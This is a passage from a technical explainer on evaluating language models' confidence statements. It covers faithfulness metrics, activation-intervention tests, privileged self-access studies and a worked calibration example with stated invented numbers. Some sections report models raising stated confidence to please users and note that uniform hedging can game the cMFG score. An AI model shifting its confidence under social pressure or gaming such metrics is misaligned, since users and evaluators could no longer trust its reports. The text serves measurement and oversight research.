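The developer can repair Model B using only a record of past answers, by replacing 90% with 70% and 60% with 40%. This makes the model calibrated on questions of this kind. The new numbers no longer equal the internal signal, but they depend on it as much as the old ones did. A faithfulness score based only on whether the numbers match would therefore fall after the repair.

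### Scores for faithfulness

Most published measures check for a match. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* defines the faithfulness of a response with *N* assertions as

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(A_n) − conf(A_n)|

Here *dec* is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the assertion judging only by its wording, as estimated by a second language model (the judge). The confidence *conf* is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the assertion. Suppose a model writes that sotorasib "probably" targets G12D, and the judge puts the decisiveness at 0.7. If 8 of the 20 further answers name a different mutation, the confidence is 0.6 and the faithfulness is 0.9, a high score even though the answer is wrong.

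A model that nearly always repeats its answers would score well just by sounding sure. To compare models fairly, the paper sorts responses into ten ranges of confidence and gives each range equal weight in the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its confidence and its cMFG is 0.5. With ordinary prompts, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70.

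Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets. The models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 when they weren't asked to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each question set. Their method, which generates prompts that tell the model to reflect on its confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models in 2026.

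These scores are harder to interpret than they look. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), like other papers, treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That holds for a model that always sounds certain, but not for every such model. If all assertions have the same decisiveness *d*, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives an average of

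1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

A model that expresses every claim with the same decisiveness *d* has a cMFG of 0.5 when *d* is 1, but 0.75 when *d* is 0.5. A model that hedged every sentence to the same middling degree would therefore score higher than leading models typically do, without showing the reader which claims to doubt. A prompt that raises cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 may only have made the model hedge more overall.

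The evaluator should also report how decisiveness and confidence vary together. Liu and colleagues found a correlation below 0.25 between average decisiveness and average confidence across question sets in 14 of the 16 models they tested.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence. Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary responses to PopQA had a cMFG of 0.59 when confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, but only 0.13 when it was measured by P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true. Liu and colleagues used sampled answers partly because the alternatives matched the models' wording poorly. Choosing a measure for that reason can make models look more faithful than they are.

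The measures compared all come from the model's outputs, and none uses the activations in its middle layers. A high score based on sampled answers means the model's wording matches how consistently it answers, but it can consistently repeat the same mistake. The developer should name the measure in advance and report the score for more than one.

Scores also vary with the judge. Liu and colleagues compared judges' ratings of short hedged answers with human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.665 for their own set-up but only 0.210 for the prompt from the original paper. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which scores individual steps of a model's reasoning, reports 0.884 for a newer judge on short texts. Scores from papers that use different judges may therefore not be comparable.

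### Changing the signal, then changing the pressure

A model's wording can match an internal signal because both follow the same cue, such as how famous a drug is. To show that the wording depends on the signal, the evaluator has to change one and see what happens to the other, and a convincing test does this in both directions.

In the first test, the evaluator changes the internal signal while keeping the question and answer fixed. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Gemma by swapping activations. If a model is calibrated and its signal is a probability, lowering the signal from 0.8 to 0.4 should lower the stated confidence from around 80% to around 40%. A fall of only two percentage points would mean that the model mostly bases its stated confidence on something else.

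A random vector of the same size should change the stated confidence much less than the real intervention does. This control proved important in Ji and colleagues' steering experiments. The evaluator should also use correctness labels to find the signal, because a direction built by contrasting high and low ratings will almost inevitably change the rating, even if it is unrelated to correctness. If the stated confidence doesn't change, or random vectors change it just as much, the claim that it reflects this signal fails, though it might still reflect a different one.

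The reverse test keeps the signal fixed and changes the phrasing or social pressure. A user might add "I'm sure you're right" or say that the question is important to them. Neither remark is evidence about the answer, so the stated confidence should not change. A remark that the drug's label gives a dose of 100 mg wouldn't suit this test, because it is evidence that a sensible model should take into account.

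Any added text changes some of the activations, so the evaluator has to read the signal again before drawing a conclusion.

| Internal signal after the remark | Stated confidence after the remark | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The statement resists this kind of pressure |
| Unchanged | Changed | The statement responds to pressure independently of the signal |
| Changed | Changed to match | The statement may be faithful, but the signal itself gives way to pressure |
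| Changed | Unchanged | The statement does not follow the signal |

Zhang and colleagues found effects from criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks, which suggests that many open models would fail the test, although their experiment did not hold an internal signal fixed. Neither direction is enough alone, because a model that always states 90% is unaffected by any kind of pressure, and a model whose rating follows its signal may still raise that rating to please the user.

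A model trained to report an internal signal may learn to produce the right report from other information, without using the signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies this problem with a task where researchers can easily verify what causes the report. Its main finding, given in the title, is that training with interventions makes this bypassing less common. Applying this to calibration would mean changing the uncertainty signal during training and rewarding reports that change with it. The signals in that paper are simple and low-level, so the result may not carry over to confidence in an answer.

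### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

A developer might also claim that the model has what researchers call privileged access, meaning it knows something about itself that an outside observer could not learn. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should describe its own state better than another model can from the same external information. Without this comparison, an accurate self-report could be just a good guess based on how language models generally behave.

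Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential version of the test in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether an answer would be an even number or what its second letter would be. The models could not write out any reasoning first. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

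In another experiment, researchers changed a trained model's behavior with further training that did not mention self-prediction. The model's predictions followed the new behavior, which is evidence against it having simply memorized facts about its earlier behavior. But the models failed on more complex tasks, such as those depending on a long output like a story, and training on self-prediction did not improve related abilities.

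Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to this kind of comparison. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better without examining its own state. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probabilities each model assigned with its answers to questions such as which sentence was better English.

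If a model has privileged access to its own states, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. Their models had not been trained to predict their own behavior, so the result does not contradict that of Binder and colleagues, whose models had. It shows that comparing Llama with GPT-4o is too easy a test, and that a close relative of the same model is a better comparison.

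Later experiments have also given mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal processes did so better than other models trained to explain them, even when the others were more capable. But the other models did better when they were similar to the model being explained, as Song and colleagues would predict.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behavior more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. The other models all came from different families, so similarity could account for some of the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the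 other predicted itself.

Another negative result concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

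Lindsey offers a way to reconcile these findings in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). On this account, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned abstractions, but this does not show that they monitor their own processing. Lindsey tests monitoring with concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to the model and checks whether the model reports it. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this is a causal test. It is closer to the intervention on an internal signal than to a comparison between predictors.

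The evidence is mostly against models having privileged access to whether their own answers are right. In an experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B learned to predict whether Llama would answer academic questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the two models could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both Llama's answers and its own, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

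A smaller Qwen model trained on the records of eight models also had an AUROC 0.265 higher than the confidence of the much larger Llama on the same kind of questions. The Qwen model worked well on new models but less well on new question sets, where it needed recalibration.

Ashuach and colleagues found an exception, an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from what each model manages to recall. But they compared probes on the activations, and a model might be unable to report information that a probe can detect.

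A model that fails a test of privileged access may still be calibrated and faithful. Its stated confidence can depend entirely on an internal signal even if another model could estimate that signal from the question. Failing the test does refute the claim that asking the model about itself gives users information they could not get from a good outside predictor.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a developer trains a model to state its confidence and tests it on 1,000 unseen questions about familiar topics and 1,000 about new ones. The numbers here are invented. In each set, the model gives 500 answers at each of two confidence levels. Training changes neither its accuracy nor the number of questions it declines.

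| Questions | At the higher level | At the lower level | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before training | States 95%, 70% right | States 85%, 50% right | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Familiar, after training | States 75%, 70% right | States 55%, 50% right | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| New, before and after | States 95%, 75% right | States 85%, 55% right | 0.25 | 0.61 |

On familiar topics, ECE has fallen from 0.30 to 0.05. With groups of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, so the remaining error is small but probably real. On new topics, the model is as overconfident as before. A combined figure could hide this, since the combined ECE would be only 0.07 if nine in ten test questions came from familiar topics.

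The unchanged AUROC shows that training did not help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Training lowered the model's stated confidence on familiar topics but did not change how it ranked answers by confidence. Simple baselines could have done as well or better. One uses a record of answers to familiar questions to replace the original 95% with 70% and 85% with 50%, and another states 60% for every answer.

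| Source of confidence | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | Brier score, familiar | Brier score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Model after training | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Original levels renamed 70% and 50% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Both baselines have a lower ECE than the trained model on familiar topics and are clearly better on new ones. They do well on new topics because accuracy there happens to be similar to accuracy on familiar topics. If accuracy on new topics were much lower, the baselines would fail there too.

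The developer can claim that stated confidence is now much closer to accuracy on unseen questions about the familiar topics, without the model becoming less accurate or answering fewer questions. Calling the model calibrated without naming those topics would be misleading. The developer also cannot claim that the model has become better at recognising its mistakes, or that the training achieved more than renaming the confidence levels would have.

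None of these figures supports a claim of transparency, because none involves an internal signal. Suppose the evaluator lowers the reading of a correctness probe from 0.75 to 0.40, and stated confidence falls by two points, the same drop as with random vectors. Suppose also that when a user says "you're obviously right", stated confidence rises by 15 points while the probe's reading stays the same. These results would refute the claim that the model reports this signal, although its calibration on familiar topics would still have improved. If the model had passed both tests, the developer could say that, on the questions tested, its stated confidence depends on the signal and does not shift under that kind of pressure, but the model would still be overconfident by 25 points on new topics.
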